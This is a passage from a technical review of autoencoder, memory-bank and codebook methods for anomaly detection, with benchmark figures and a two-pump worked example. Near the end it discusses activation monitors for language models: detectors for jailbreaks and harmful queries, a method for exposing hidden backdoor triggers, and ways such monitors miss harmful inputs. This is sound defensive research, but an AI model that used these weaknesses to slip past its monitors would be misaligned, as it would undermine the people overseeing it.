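For the digits, Yamaç and colleagues also tried a second stage. They froze the trained autoencoder and trained a second one on its nine-number codes, expanding them to 60 numbers. The frozen decoder then turned the second autoencoder's output back into an image. Some versions added a sparsity penalty or masking, which hides parts of the input during training. The scores below use the image error. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It is calculated at a threshold that about 5 percent of normal digits exceed.

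| Training | AUROC, one stage | AUROC, two stages | F1, one stage | F1, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, two-number code | 0.866 | – | 0.693 | – |
| Reconstruction, nine-number code | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| with sparsity | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| with masking | 0.881 | 0.882 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| with masking and sparsity | 0.884 | 0.886 | 0.769 | 0.770 |
| Denoising | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
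| Push-and-pull | 0.897 | 0.909 | 0.792 | 0.798 |
| with sparsity | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.793 | 0.808 |
| with masking | 0.902 | 0.913 | 0.790 | 0.794 |
| with masking and sparsity | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.788 | 0.815 |

Push-and-pull by itself raises the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.897, an increase smaller than the variation between training runs. Adding the second stage gives larger gains, but only with push-and-pull, because a second stage trained on reconstruction alone is wide enough to copy the codes it receives. Adding sparsity doesn't reliably help. It lowered the two-stage AUROC from 0.816 to 0.782 when the normal digits were 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9.

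The benefit varied on other data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with one class at a time treated as normal, the average AUROC was 0.690 for plain reconstruction, 0.693 for denoising and 0.713 for push-and-pull. On MNIST, with one digit at a time treated as normal, denoising alone raised the average AUROC from 0.947 to 0.985, and the push added less than 0.01. For these benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues chose the training checkpoint using a validation set that included anomalies, which an engineer with only normal data couldn't do.

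When trained on clean photographs and tested on degraded ones, push-and-pull gave some protection beyond the perturbations sampled in training. Those perturbations were blur, noise, resizing and compression, and did not include rain or underwater haze. Push-and-pull still raised the average AUROC from 0.440 to 0.946 on rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 on underwater images. The clean test photographs came from a different collection, so differences in content or resolution may account for some of this improvement. On the faintest blur, plain reconstruction did better, with an AUROC of 0.727 against 0.608 for push-and-pull.

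### The digits that slip through

To find out which digits escape detection, Yamaç and colleagues compared the two-stage network's image error with its latent error, which is how much the second stage changes the code. They set the two thresholds to flag about 5 percent of normal digits between them.

| Abnormal digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by latent error | Flagged by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
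| 0 | 95% | 33% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 97% | 44% | 2% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% | 17% |
| 6 | 58% | 39% | 36% |
| 8 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 87% |

The 1s and 9s nearly always pass the image test. Yamaç and colleagues attribute the 1s to join blindness, because a 1 lies among the mixtures of 4, 5 and 7, so the first stage keeps it and the second stage removes it. The latent errors support this, but there may be another cause as well. After the second stage, many 1s come back looking like 7s, yet the image error flags only 12 percent of them, so faithful copying cannot explain the small error. A 1 has few bright pixels, so even a wrong reconstruction may produce only a small error, much as Finke and colleagues found with simple jets.

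A narrower range can't help with many of the 9s, because they are so close to a normal digit, pixel by pixel, that even the ideal union would give them small errors. Yamaç and colleagues suggest using a distance measure that suits the task better than raw pixel distance.

Tighter reconstruction also makes it harder to separate anomalies from the normal groups using code scores. In all 16 push-and-pull configurations examined, the second stage moved the codes of anomalies closer to those of the normal groups.

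### The dispute over bottlenecks

A simpler remedy than a new loss is a smaller code. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that a small enough code makes more elaborate designs unnecessary. They begin with a proof about copying. Let $d$ be the length of the code and $D$ the width of the layers on either side of it. If linear maps $W_1$ and $W_2$ lead into and out of the code, copying requires

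$$W_1W_2 = I_D$$

where $I_D$ is the $D \times D$ identity matrix. That makes $D^2$ equations with $2Dd$ unknown weights, from which Cai and colleagues conclude that the network can't copy if $d < D/2$. The ranks of the matrices give a stronger result. The product on the left has rank at most $d$ and the identity has rank $D$, so any $d$ below $D$ rules out copying.

Either version rules out only a network that copies every input. The pump autoencoder doesn't do that, yet it reconstructs M and F exactly. Bouman and Heskes chose their two-number code partly to show that a network can reconstruct anomalies accurately without an identity shortcut.

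Cai and colleagues accept that small codes let some anomalies through, and they add an argument from information theory. They treat an abnormal scan as a healthy scan plus a lesion. The ideal code would hold all the information about the healthy scan and none about the lesion, so its entropy, the amount of information it carries, should match that of the normal data. Ordinary training ensures that the code carries enough information but doesn't prevent it from carrying more. Shortening the code is a simple way to limit the excess. The weakness is that an engineer can match the entropy only on normal data, which doesn't determine how the autoencoder will encode anomalies.

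Cai and colleagues' experiments do show that code length matters. On RSNA, a set of chest X-rays, cutting the code from 128 numbers to four raised the AUROC from 0.605 to 0.729. On brain scans with tumours, the AUROC peaked at 0.871 with 32 numbers, then fell to 0.708 with four and 0.366 with one. A length that suits X-rays can therefore make a detector for brain scans much worse. Cai and colleagues found the best lengths from test results that included anomalies, which they call undesirable. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, also finds that code length is the most effective control and that choosing the best value is still an open problem. The rival designs all kept a 16-number code, which weakens the claim that a plain autoencoder with a well-chosen code length beats more complex designs.

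*Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) gives evidence for short codes in another field, particle physics. As the code grew from four numbers to eight and then 12, an ordinary autoencoder reconstructed collisions better but generally detected anomalies less well.

Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, argue that designers should not assume they need a bottleneck. They removed it by making the code at least as long as the input, by adding skip connections that carry information around the code, or by doing both. In one test, the normal data were CIFAR photographs and the anomalies were SVHN images of house numbers. The best network with a bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.699 with a longer code and 0.849 with skip connections. Across all their datasets, the average rose from 0.825 to 0.835 with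 a longer code alone and to 0.866 with skip connections.

The bottleneck did better when clothing images were normal and handwritten digits were abnormal. In that test, adding skip connections lowered a plain autoencoder's score from 0.986 to 0.912, and lengthening the code as well lowered it to 0.858. Yong and Brintrup don't report results with the normal and abnormal image sets swapped, so the scores may partly reflect which set is simpler.

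Yong and Brintrup suggest that these networks don't learn to copy because nonlinear layers and the training procedure make an exact copy hard to find. They also point to earlier findings that very wide autoencoders sometimes return the nearest training example, which would help detection. *Walking the Tightrope* (2019) had already reported that convolutional autoencoders don't simply copy the input, even when the code is as large as the input. Even Cai and colleagues found that on chest X-rays, lengthening the code past 512 numbers no longer reduced the error, and abnormal images kept larger errors than normal ones.

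None of this shows that wide codes are safe. Yong and Brintrup say they have no proof that such networks never learn to copy, and the photograph experiment by Yamaç and colleagues comes close to a counterexample. Their plain autoencoder had a code three quarters the size of the image. It reproduced clean photographs with a typical error of less than a thousandth of the brightness range, and did almost as well on heavily blurred ones. Its average AUROC over 16 kinds of degradation was 0.504. The same architecture with push-and-pull training reached 0.929, though its typical error on clean photographs was about ten times as large.

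The two camps are partly answering different questions, since code length limits what a network could return, while training determines what it does return within that limit. A short code prevents the network from copying every input, but it can still let particular anomalies through. A network with a long code may still detect those anomalies if it happens not to learn to reconstruct them. Recent designs often restrict both the code and what the network learns. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) adds noise to narrow bottlenecks, on the grounds that preventing the network from copying every input doesn't by itself separate normal from abnormal inputs. *BoRAD* (2026) warns that too much capacity lets abnormal content through to the decoder, and that compression alone can preserve a shortcut if it is the easiest way to meet the training objective.

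### One number for two pumps

The pump example shows what a narrower code gains. The normal data vary most between the two groups, as one pressure rises and the other falls. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code therefore keeps only the line through the mean, (0.75, 0.75, 0), in that direction. Every point on the line has pressures that add up to 1.5 and a vibration reading of 0. For an input $(x, y, z)$ the squared error is

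$$E = \frac{(x+y-1.5)^2}{2} + z^2$$

Normal points now have errors of up to 0.125, because a running pump's pressure can be anywhere from 1 to 2. The table compares the one-number code, the two-number code, and an ideal detector whose range is just the two pressure axes. The last row shows an extra anomaly.

| Point | Error, two-number code | Error, one-number code | Error, ideal union |
|---|---|---|---|
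| Normal points | 0 | 0 to 0.125 | 0 |
| M (0.75, 0.75, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| F (10, 0, 0) | 0 | 36.125 | 0 |
| L (1.5, 0, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| (10, −8.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 72.25 |

The shorter code catches F and still catches L. It misses M, which now scores below almost every normal point. It also misses (10, −8.5, 0) and every other point on the line, however far out. A working pump might never produce a pressure of −8.5, but a faulty sensor or an attacker could give that reading. Narrowing the bottleneck shrinks the blind region from a plane to an infinite line.

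The one-number code is also less sensitive. If the vibration reading in L were 0.3 instead of 0.4, L's error would be 0.09. With the two-number code, that would still be higher than the error of every normal point, but with the one-number code, about 15 percent of normal points would have a higher error.

Besides reducing the range's dimensions, a designer can limit how far it extends. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, Diop and Plantevit (2026) encode an input by how well it fits a set of learned intervals, such as "pressure between 1 and 2". They prove that inputs far outside all the intervals collapse to nearly the same code, so the decoder can't extend its outputs to match them. On 48 datasets, their detector had the best average rank among 23 methods. An input collapses fully only if it lies beyond the intervals in every reading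 that they constrain. The result also doesn't cover gaps between groups, where M lies.

Before scoring, Diop and Plantevit clip each reading to the range seen in training. They consider this unlikely to hide anomalies and observed no case where it did. But it would hide F, because clipping would change F's pressure from 10 to 2, and (2, 0, 0) is a normal point.

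## A memory bank of normal examples

A memory bank restricts the decoder's input to patterns learned from normal data, whereas a bottleneck limits how much information the decoder receives. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed the memory-augmented autoencoder (MemAE) in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* as a direct remedy for autoencoders that reconstruct anomalies well.

### How MemAE rebuilds an input

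MemAE has a memory of $N$ slots between its encoder and decoder. Each slot $m_i$ is a learned vector of the same length as the code $z$. The code never reaches the decoder and serves only as a query for looking up slots. The network computes the cosine similarity between the code and each slot, which depends on their directions but not their lengths, and a softmax turns the similarities into weights:

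$$d_i = \frac{z \cdot m_i}{\|z\|\,\|m_i\|}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(d_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(d_j)}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The next step, hard shrinkage, sets every weight that does not exceed a threshold $\lambda$ to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1 again. The decoder then receives the blend

$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{w}_i\, m_i$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ are the weights after shrinkage. Gong and colleagues recommend a threshold between $1/N$ and $3/N$. This is very small, but so are the weights. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large as another. With 2,000 slots, even the best match gets less than 0.4 percent of the total, and without the threshold every reconstruction would use all 2,000 slots.

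Training adjusts the slots together with the encoder and decoder. For each normal example it minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\hat{w}_i \log \hat{w}_i$$

with $\alpha = 0.0002$. The sum is the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one slot has all the weight and highest when all slots share it equally. Training therefore favours reconstructions from few slots. After training, the slots stay fixed and the detector uses the ordinary reconstruction error as its score. When Gong and colleagues trained MemAE on images of the digit 5 and gave it a 9, it returned a 5 of a similar shape.

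Because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, every blend lies somewhere between the slots. The decoder therefore receives a vector from the same bounded region, however extreme the input is. A memory bank thus prevents the unlimited extrapolation that Bouman and Heskes proved for linear autoencoders, but it does not prevent interpolation.

### Two slots for two pumps

In the pump example, suppose the memory has one slot for each pump, at (1.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1.5, 0), and the encoder and decoder pass the readings on unchanged. If the detector can blend the slots in any proportion and picks the blend closest to the input, it can return any point on the line segment between the two slots.

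The first slot is the closest it can come to F, which is at (10, 0, 0), so the squared error is $8.5^2 = 72.25$ and the detector catches F. But M, at (0.75, 0.75, 0), is an equal blend of the two slots and has an error of 0. Adding more slots along the two pump axes doesn't help, because M still lies between them.

This is why Gong and colleagues restrict blending. They use shrinkage to remove combinations of many slots with small weights, which may reconstruct some anomalies well. But M needs only two slots and is equally similar to both, so they get equal weights and any threshold either keeps both or removes both. The entropy term doesn't guarantee that M is caught either, because it acts only on normal examples during training. A rule that allows only one slot per reconstruction would catch M, with an error of 1.125. A trained MemAE might also catch it, because a nonlinear decoder doesn't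 necessarily turn the average of two codes into the average of two inputs.

### What the memory gains

Gong and colleagues compared MemAE with the same autoencoder without a memory, and with a version whose memory had neither shrinkage nor the entropy term. They tested the models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, treating one class at a time as normal, and on three sets of surveillance video and KDDCUP99, a set of network connections. Attacks make up 80 percent of KDDCUP99, so by convention they count as normal. The scores are F1 for KDDCUP99 and AUROC for the other datasets.

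| Data | No memory | Memory without sparsity | MemAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| UCSD Ped2 (video) | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| CUHK Avenue (video) | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| ShanghaiTech (video) | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.712 |
| KDDCUP99 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 0.964 |

MemAE did best on all six, but the gains were modest. On ShanghaiTech, the memory lowered the score unless its weights were sparse. On Ped2, removing only the shrinkage step lowered the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.932, and removing only the entropy term lowered it to 0.937. A plain autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on its code reached 0.929, so the penalty gave about half of MemAE's gain on Ped2 without any memory.

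The number of slots ranged from 50 for the network connections to 2,000 for video. Gong and colleagues varied the number on Ped2 and found that any sufficiently large memory worked well. But a later paper, *Appearance Blur-driven AutoEncoder and Motion-guided Memory Module for Video Anomaly Detection* (2024), says that a memory that is too small loses some of the variety in normal data, while one that is too large helps to reconstruct anomalies.

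### Blends that fit too well or too badly

A test on factory images supports both parts of that warning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt MemAE in *Divide-and-Assemble* and tested it on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, some with defects. When the encoder shrank the image 16-fold, MemAE reconstructed neither the defects nor some of the normal regions. When the encoder shrank it twofold, MemAE reconstructed the defects and the normal regions perfectly. Its average AUROC was 0.802, against 0.794 for the same autoencoder without a memory.

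Hou and colleagues blame the size of the stored patterns. For images, MemAE can look up slots separately for each position in the encoder's output, and a small enough piece of a defect looks like a small piece of something normal. For example, diagonal and vertical stripes consist of the same light and dark dots. Hou and colleagues therefore stored larger blocks. The AUROC was 0.716 with the largest blocks, 0.845 with the second-smallest, and 0.813 with the smallest. Adding a second network that compares the overall content of the input and the reconstruction raised the best AUROC to 0.895. As with code length, an engineer with only normal data can't use this comparison to choose the block size. *Visual Anomaly Detection Via Partition Memory Bank Module and Error Estimation* (2022) objects that blocks can also be recombined into anomalies.

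Another option is to retrieve only the closest slot instead of blending several. *Proxy-bridged Image Reconstruction Network for Anomaly Detection in Medical Images* (2021) does this because a combination of slots might reconstruct some anomalies well. This makes the memory a form of vector quantization. According to the paper, a single slot is enough because the network predicts simple patterns.

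Such restrictions lose detail when the data are richer. Bouman and Heskes accept that a memory can limit reconstruction far from the normal data, but say it severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct anything and makes training much more complicated. Yang, Xiang and Zhang (2020) support the objection about reconstruction with figures in *Improving unsupervised anomaly localization by applying multi-scale memories to autoencoders*. They measured how well each detector's error map overlapped the actual defects in MVTec AD. A plain autoencoder scored 0.790 and MemAE 0.761. Giving each image resolution its own memory raised the score to 0.777, still below the plain autoencoder. On the three video datasets, the same change improved on MemAE by 0.008 to 0.019.

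*Learning Memory-guided Normality for Anomaly Detection* (Park, Noh and Ham, 2020) preserves detail by giving the decoder the original code as well as the blend. The decoder can then reconstruct an anomaly from the code without using the slots, which removes the guarantee that made the memory attractive. *Re Learning Memory Guided Normality for Anomaly Detection* (Stephen and Menon, 2021) repeats the experiments with and without the memory. For reconstruction, the memory raised the AUROC on CUHK Avenue from 0.811 to 0.831 but lowered it on Ped2 from 0.885 to 0.873 and on ShanghaiTech from 0.677 to 0.641. On ShanghaiTech, every part of every frame matched the same one of the ten slots, so a memory may contain far fewer patterns than it has slots. Stephen and Menon could reproduce the original ShanghaiTech scores after they added a training term that spread the use of the slots evenly.

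Blended memories are still used where normal patterns are few and regular. In *MemNMF*, Saengthong and Shinozaki (2026) reconstruct a machine's sound from typical normal spectra. They report gains over a standard autoencoder, especially when background noise changes. *Prospecting MeerKAT Continuum Data for Enigmatic Radio Sources* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison on astronomical data in which memory autoencoders detected anomalies better than any other single model.

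### Nearest neighbours without a decoder

A detector may not need a decoder if the aim is to measure how far an input is from stored normal patterns. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) describes PatchCore, a detector without one. PatchCore passes each normal photograph through an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and stores the classifier's activations for every small patch. For a new photograph, it finds the distance from each patch to the nearest stored patch. The score for the whole image is the largest of these distances, adjusted upwards if the nearest stored patch is itself unusual.

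A full bank is slow to search, so PatchCore keeps a subset. It repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those already chosen, which covers rare normal patterns better than a random sample. On MVTec AD, the AUROC was 0.991 with 25 percent of the patches and 0.990 with 1 percent. The 1 percent bank misclassified 49 of 1,725 test images, compared with 42 for the 25 percent bank. The 1 percent bank took 0.17 seconds per image, and the full bank took 0.6 seconds.

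These scores are far above MemAE's 0.802 on the same dataset, but PatchCore does more than drop the decoder. It also uses features learned from ImageNet, while MemAE learns everything from the normal photographs. Pretrained features alone are not enough, since SPADE, an earlier nearest-neighbour detector that also used them, scored 0.855. Roth and colleagues found more direct evidence against learned slots when they compared ways to shrink the bank. Much as MemAE does, they trained a small set of vectors so that blends of them would reproduce the full bank, but keeping a well-spread subset of real patches worked better.

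In the pump example, a nearest-neighbour bank can store the readings themselves. The table gives squared distances so that they can be compared with the earlier errors. The four slots are at 1.25 and 1.75 on each pump's axis.

| Point | Two slots, best blend | Two slots, nearest | Four slots, nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal points | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.0625 |
| M (0.75, 0.75, 0) | 0 | 1.125 | 0.8125 |
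| F (10, 0, 0) | 72.25 | 72.25 | 68.0625 |
| L (1.5, 0, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.2225 |
| (10, −8.5, 0) | 144.5 | 144.5 | 140.3125 |

With two slots, the nearest-neighbour detector catches M and F, but 20 percent of normal points score higher than L. With four slots, every anomaly scores higher than every normal point. Unlike a learned range, the bank doesn't extend a pattern beyond the examples or fill the gap between groups.

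Nearest-neighbour scoring can also miss anomalies. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCon*, point out that a defective patch may happen to lie close to one stored patch, and that a larger bank makes this more likely. Their detector finds the five nearest stored patches, blends them with more weight on closer ones, and scores the input by its distance from the blend. It repeats this for several banks and several layers of the image network, then combines the results. On VisA, another set of factory images, these changes together raised the AUROC from 0.978 to 0.991, using 1 percent of the patches throughout. On MVTec AD the AUROC rose only from 0.995 to 0.997, though the detector located defects more precisely.

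Blending also reproduces M exactly with the two original pump slots, because M is equally far from both and Chae and colleagues' weights are therefore equal. They chose distance-based weights to address a related danger, by separating patches inside the normal region from patches that are merely equidistant from several stored ones. Those weights can't help when the distances are equal. A larger bank would reduce the problem if all five neighbours came from the same group, but M's neighbours come equally from both. Their benchmark results suggest that such cases are uncommon among factory defects.

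### Gaps in the bank

A nearest-neighbour detector flags inputs that are far from every normal example in its memory bank, so it raises false alarms on rare normal inputs. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) studies how to add the missing examples once a detector is in use. When an inspector marks a flagged photograph as normal, the system adds patches from it to a PatchCore bank, but only those that are farther from the bank than a typical normal patch. Adding the others could change decisions that were already correct.

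They began with ten normal photographs per product and used the dataset's labels to simulate the inspector. They computed scores on photographs the inspector had not reviewed. The corrections closed a median of 66 percent of the gap to a bank built from the full training set, and they significantly improved results in 12 of the 15 categories. Full banks also had gaps in coverage. For toothbrushes, whose training set has only 60 photographs, corrections with the filter raised the AUROC from 0.826 to 0.927. Removing stored patches near missed defects had almost no effect.

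This repair depends on the inspector's judgement. If the inspector marks a defect as normal, it enters the bank, and later defects like it will score low. Chae and colleagues warn of a similar problem with abnormal patterns that recur in the training photographs.

### A bank for a language model

A product on an assembly line varies in relatively few ways. According to Abbas and colleagues, a typical MVTec AD category supplies about 200,000 patch vectors, and keeping 1 percent gives banks of 470 to 3,065 vectors. A language model produces that many activation vectors at one layer from roughly two novels' worth of text, which is a tiny sample of what people ask a general-purpose model to do. A bank for such a model would need examples from many languages, programming tasks, subjects and styles, and from both the beginning and middle of long conversations.

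The number of examples needed can grow very quickly with the number of ways in which normal data vary. Each pump group varies in one direction, over a range of length 1, and two slots per group were enough to separate L. Suppose instead that a group varied independently in $d$ directions, each over the same range, and that the bank had $k$ evenly spaced slots per direction. The normal point farthest from any slot would then have a squared distance of

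$$\frac{d}{4k^2}$$

To keep this below 0.16, the squared distance from L to the normal data, $k$ must be greater than $1.25\sqrt{d}$. Ten directions need four slots each, for a total of $4^{10}$, or about a million. Twenty directions need six each, for a total of $6^{20}$, or about 3.7 million billion. Activations do not fill their space evenly, so a real bank could be much smaller than such a grid. Its required size can't be calculated from the number of dimensions alone.

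The bank would also need a lot of storage and computation. A billion activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, take up about 8 terabytes. Keeping 1 percent leaves 10 million vectors and 82 gigabytes. Comparing one token's activations with all 10 million takes about 80 billion arithmetic operations, ten times what Cunningham and colleagues estimate for running a 4-billion-parameter reviewer. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) shows how to build a bank from a stream by summarising and merging small batches, so the full set never has to fit in memory. Approximate search would reduce the number of comparisons, but when Roth and colleagues tried it on a full PatchCore bank, the AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.980. An engineer would also have to rebuild the bank whenever further training changed the model's activations.

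Better coverage could make harmful inputs harder to detect. As more legitimate security questions are added to the bank, a request for help with an attack is more likely to be close to one of them.

Apparently no one has published a test of a memory bank meant to cover the ordinary activations of a general-purpose language model. Johnston and colleagues tested a related score, the local outlier factor, but only against small sets of trusted prompts. Other researchers have avoided the coverage problem by storing harmful examples instead. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a bank that contains only harmful queries, because these form a tight cluster while harmless queries vary widely. The method represents each query by the probabilities the model assigns to certain possible first tokens of its answer, and flags queries close to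 the bank. *JailDAM* (2025), a detector for models that accept images and text, compares each input with a bank of unsafe concepts and passes the similarities to an autoencoder. Both designs need a description of the harm in advance, which a bank of normal examples was meant to avoid.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a second language model in place of the bank. They train a publicly available model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless text, then flag prompts on which the two models' activations differ. They report that the method reliably exposes hidden behaviours, such as responses to a secret trigger. The harmless text doesn't contain the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn to reproduce the response to it. Unlike a bank, the second model can match the suspect model on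 harmless prompts outside its training text. This generalisation reduces false alarms, but it would hide an anomaly if it extended to the trigger.

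## Factory inspection on network features

PatchCore compares a photograph's activations with stored ones. Other factory detectors train a reconstructor on such activations, which vision researchers call features. The weights of the vision network that produces them stay fixed while the reconstructor learns. Scoring a language model's activations by reconstruction error is the same method, so factory inspection provides years of evidence on how well reconstruction works on another network's activations.

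The frozen network divides a photograph into a grid of patches and computes a feature vector for each one. The reconstructor takes in all the vectors and outputs a reconstruction of each. The errors at the patches form a map of suspicious areas, and the image's score is usually the highest value on the map or the average of the highest 1 percent, so one bad patch can be enough to flag a product. Freezing the vision network prevents the system from reaching zero error by learning to give every photograph the same features.

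### One model for many products

The standard benchmark, MVTec-AD, has 3,629 normal photographs for training, and 467 normal and 1,258 defective ones for testing. VisA, another benchmark, covers 12 products, including circuit boards and scenes with several objects. Engineers used to train a separate detector for each product, which meant storing and maintaining hundreds of networks in a large factory. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) instead trained one network on all 15 MVTec-AD categories without product labels.

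Existing detectors did much worse in this setting. DRAEM, which learns to repair artificial defects, fell from an AUROC of 0.980 with separate models to 0.881 with one model. CutPaste, which learns to recognise pieces of a photograph pasted in the wrong place, fell from 0.961 to 0.775.

For a reconstructor, pooling the products makes copying more attractive. Take a single linear layer with weight matrix $W$. To reconstruct the normal data perfectly, it must satisfy

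$$xW = x$$

for every normal feature vector $x$. If the vectors from one product span only a few directions, many matrices satisfy this, and they treat other inputs in different ways. Each new product can add directions. Once the normal data span the whole space, the only solution is the identity matrix, which copies everything.

The pump example shows the same effect if the detector must also cover a second machine, whose normal readings have the form $(0, 0, t)$. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both machines' normal readings perfectly needs a three-number code and returns every input unchanged. L, the one anomaly that the original autoencoder caught, then has an error of zero too.

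A short enough code would prevent an autoencoder from copying its input completely, as Cai et al. argue in the dispute over bottlenecks. But the reconstructor in You et al. only reduces each patch from 272 numbers to 256.

### Lower loss, worse detection

You et al. watched the identity shortcut develop during training. They trained three networks to reconstruct the same features and measured detection every ten passes through the data. The networks were a plain stack of fully connected layers, a convolutional network, and a transformer, which lets each patch draw on information from the others. In all three, the error on normal data kept falling, while the AUROC rose to a peak and then dropped sharply, though it dropped least in the transformer. When the researchers turned the reconstructed features back into pictures, the defects were still there.

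They then repeated the test, training a separate fully connected network for each product. This time detection kept improving as the loss fell. The pooled network had a lower reconstruction error than the separate ones but was much worse at detecting defects. An engineer who compared the two by their loss would therefore have chosen the worse detector. The engineer also couldn't have stopped training when detection peaked, because finding the peak requires photographs of defective products, which the engineer doesn't have.

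The researchers explain the transformer's advantage with a one-layer calculation. In an attention layer, each position has a query vector, which the layer compares with every patch. The output at that position is a weighted average of the patches, with most of the weight on the best matches. If the input is a matrix $x$ with one row per patch and $C$ numbers per row, and $q$ holds the queries, the output is

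$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q x^\top}{\sqrt{C}}\right) x$$

The layer can copy its input only if each position gives a weight of 1 to its own patch and 0 to all the others. The design by You and colleagues learns its queries during training and then uses the same queries for every photograph. These queries match normal features, so a defective patch should match its query less well, and the output should draw more on other patches.

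You et al. call this analysis rough. A query could also learn to recognise a patch's position, which the network adds to the patch's features, and then copy whatever is there. Their transformer had learned queries and still drifted towards copying.

### Masks, queries and noise

Their detector, UniAD, therefore adds three obstacles to copying. It supplies learned queries at every layer of the decoder, not only at the start as in an ordinary transformer. It also masks each patch's attention to itself and its neighbours. The masked block is 7 by 7 patches on a 14 by 14 grid, or a quarter of the photograph for a patch near the centre. Finally, it adds random noise to the features during training and makes the network recover the clean version, which is called feature jittering. At the chosen setting, the noise vector is typically about 1.2 times as long as the feature vector, so copying the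 input would give a large training error.

| Design | AUROC on MVTec-AD |
|---|---|
| Transformer without learned queries | 0.695 |
| Learned queries in the first decoder layer | 0.876 |
| Learned queries in every decoder layer | 0.950 |
| First-layer queries and noise | 0.950 |
| First-layer queries and masking | 0.961 |
| Queries in every layer, masking and noise | 0.965 |

With the first set of queries in place, any one of the three added obstacles recovers most of the remaining loss, and combining them adds little. The full detector scored almost the same with one model for all products (0.965) as with one per product (0.966).

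The size of the mask matters because neighbouring patches look alike. When the mask hid only the patch itself, the AUROC was 0.946, presumably because the network could copy from the patches around it. If a defect was wider than the masked block, the network could still reconstruct it from the parts left visible. You et al. compared mask sizes and noise levels on MVTec-AD's photographs of defective items. As with code length, normal data alone can't show which settings are best.

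### Replacing features with codebook entries

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Vector Quantized Transformer for Multi-class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, block copying with vector quantization. Unlike MemAE, their detector, HVQ-Trans, allows no blending in the lookup. It replaces each encoded patch $h$ with the nearest entry in a learned codebook $e_1, \dots, e_K$:

$$z = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \|h - e_j\|^2$$

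The lookup can return only one of $K$ vectors, all learned from normal photographs, however unusual the patch is. The decoder rebuilds the features from these vectors, so a scratched patch should be reconstructed as an unscratched one.

The lookup makes training harder. A tiny change in $h$ usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the gradient, the signal that tells the encoder how to improve, is zero almost everywhere. Lu and colleagues use a standard workaround. They calculate how the loss would change if the chosen entry moved, then pass that gradient to the encoder as if it applied to $h$. They also add

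$$\|\mathrm{sg}(h) - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|h - \mathrm{sg}(e_k)\|^2$$

to the loss, where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a value that training treats as fixed. The part with $\mathrm{sg}(h)$ pulls the entry towards the patches that use it. The part with $\mathrm{sg}(e_k)$ keeps the encoder's output close to its entry, so that it doesn't keep switching between entries.

Another difficulty is codebook collapse, in which some entries drop out of use and the rest can't represent all the normal data. To counter this, HVQ-Trans uses a separate codebook for each of its four encoder layers. It quantizes the most abstract layer first, then combines the result with the features of each other layer before looking up that layer's entry. This scored 0.980, compared with 0.949 when each layer's lookup used only its own features. Increasing the codebook size from 256 to 512 entries raised the score from 0.970 to 0.980,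 but increasing it to 1,024 lowered it to 0.971.

| Design | AUROC on MVTec-AD |
|---|---|
| No quantization | 0.705 |
| One codebook | 0.962 |
| Several layers of codebooks | 0.971 |
| With the transport method | 0.974 |
| With product-specific codebooks and output networks | 0.976 |
| With both additions | 0.980 |

HVQ-Trans uses a transport method to match a photograph's encoded patches to the codebook entries as a group. The method draws the two sets together during training and adds the distance between them to the anomaly score during testing. The score therefore depends on that distance as well as on reconstruction error.

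Quantization produced a large gain, from 0.705 to 0.962, over a transformer that had almost nothing to stop it from copying its input. UniAD rose from a similar 0.695 to 0.965 without a codebook, so quantization seems to be one of several effective ways to prevent copying. The quantized model's final score of 0.980 also depends on product labels in training, which UniAD does not use. The best version without labels scored 0.974.

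To check that the codebook controls the output, Lu and colleagues made the network rebuild part of a photograph using another product's codebook entries. The rebuilt middle of a cable looked like a wire grid. They acknowledge that quantization also loses information about normal photographs, but their method relies on the loss being greater for defective ones.

### Two entries for two pumps

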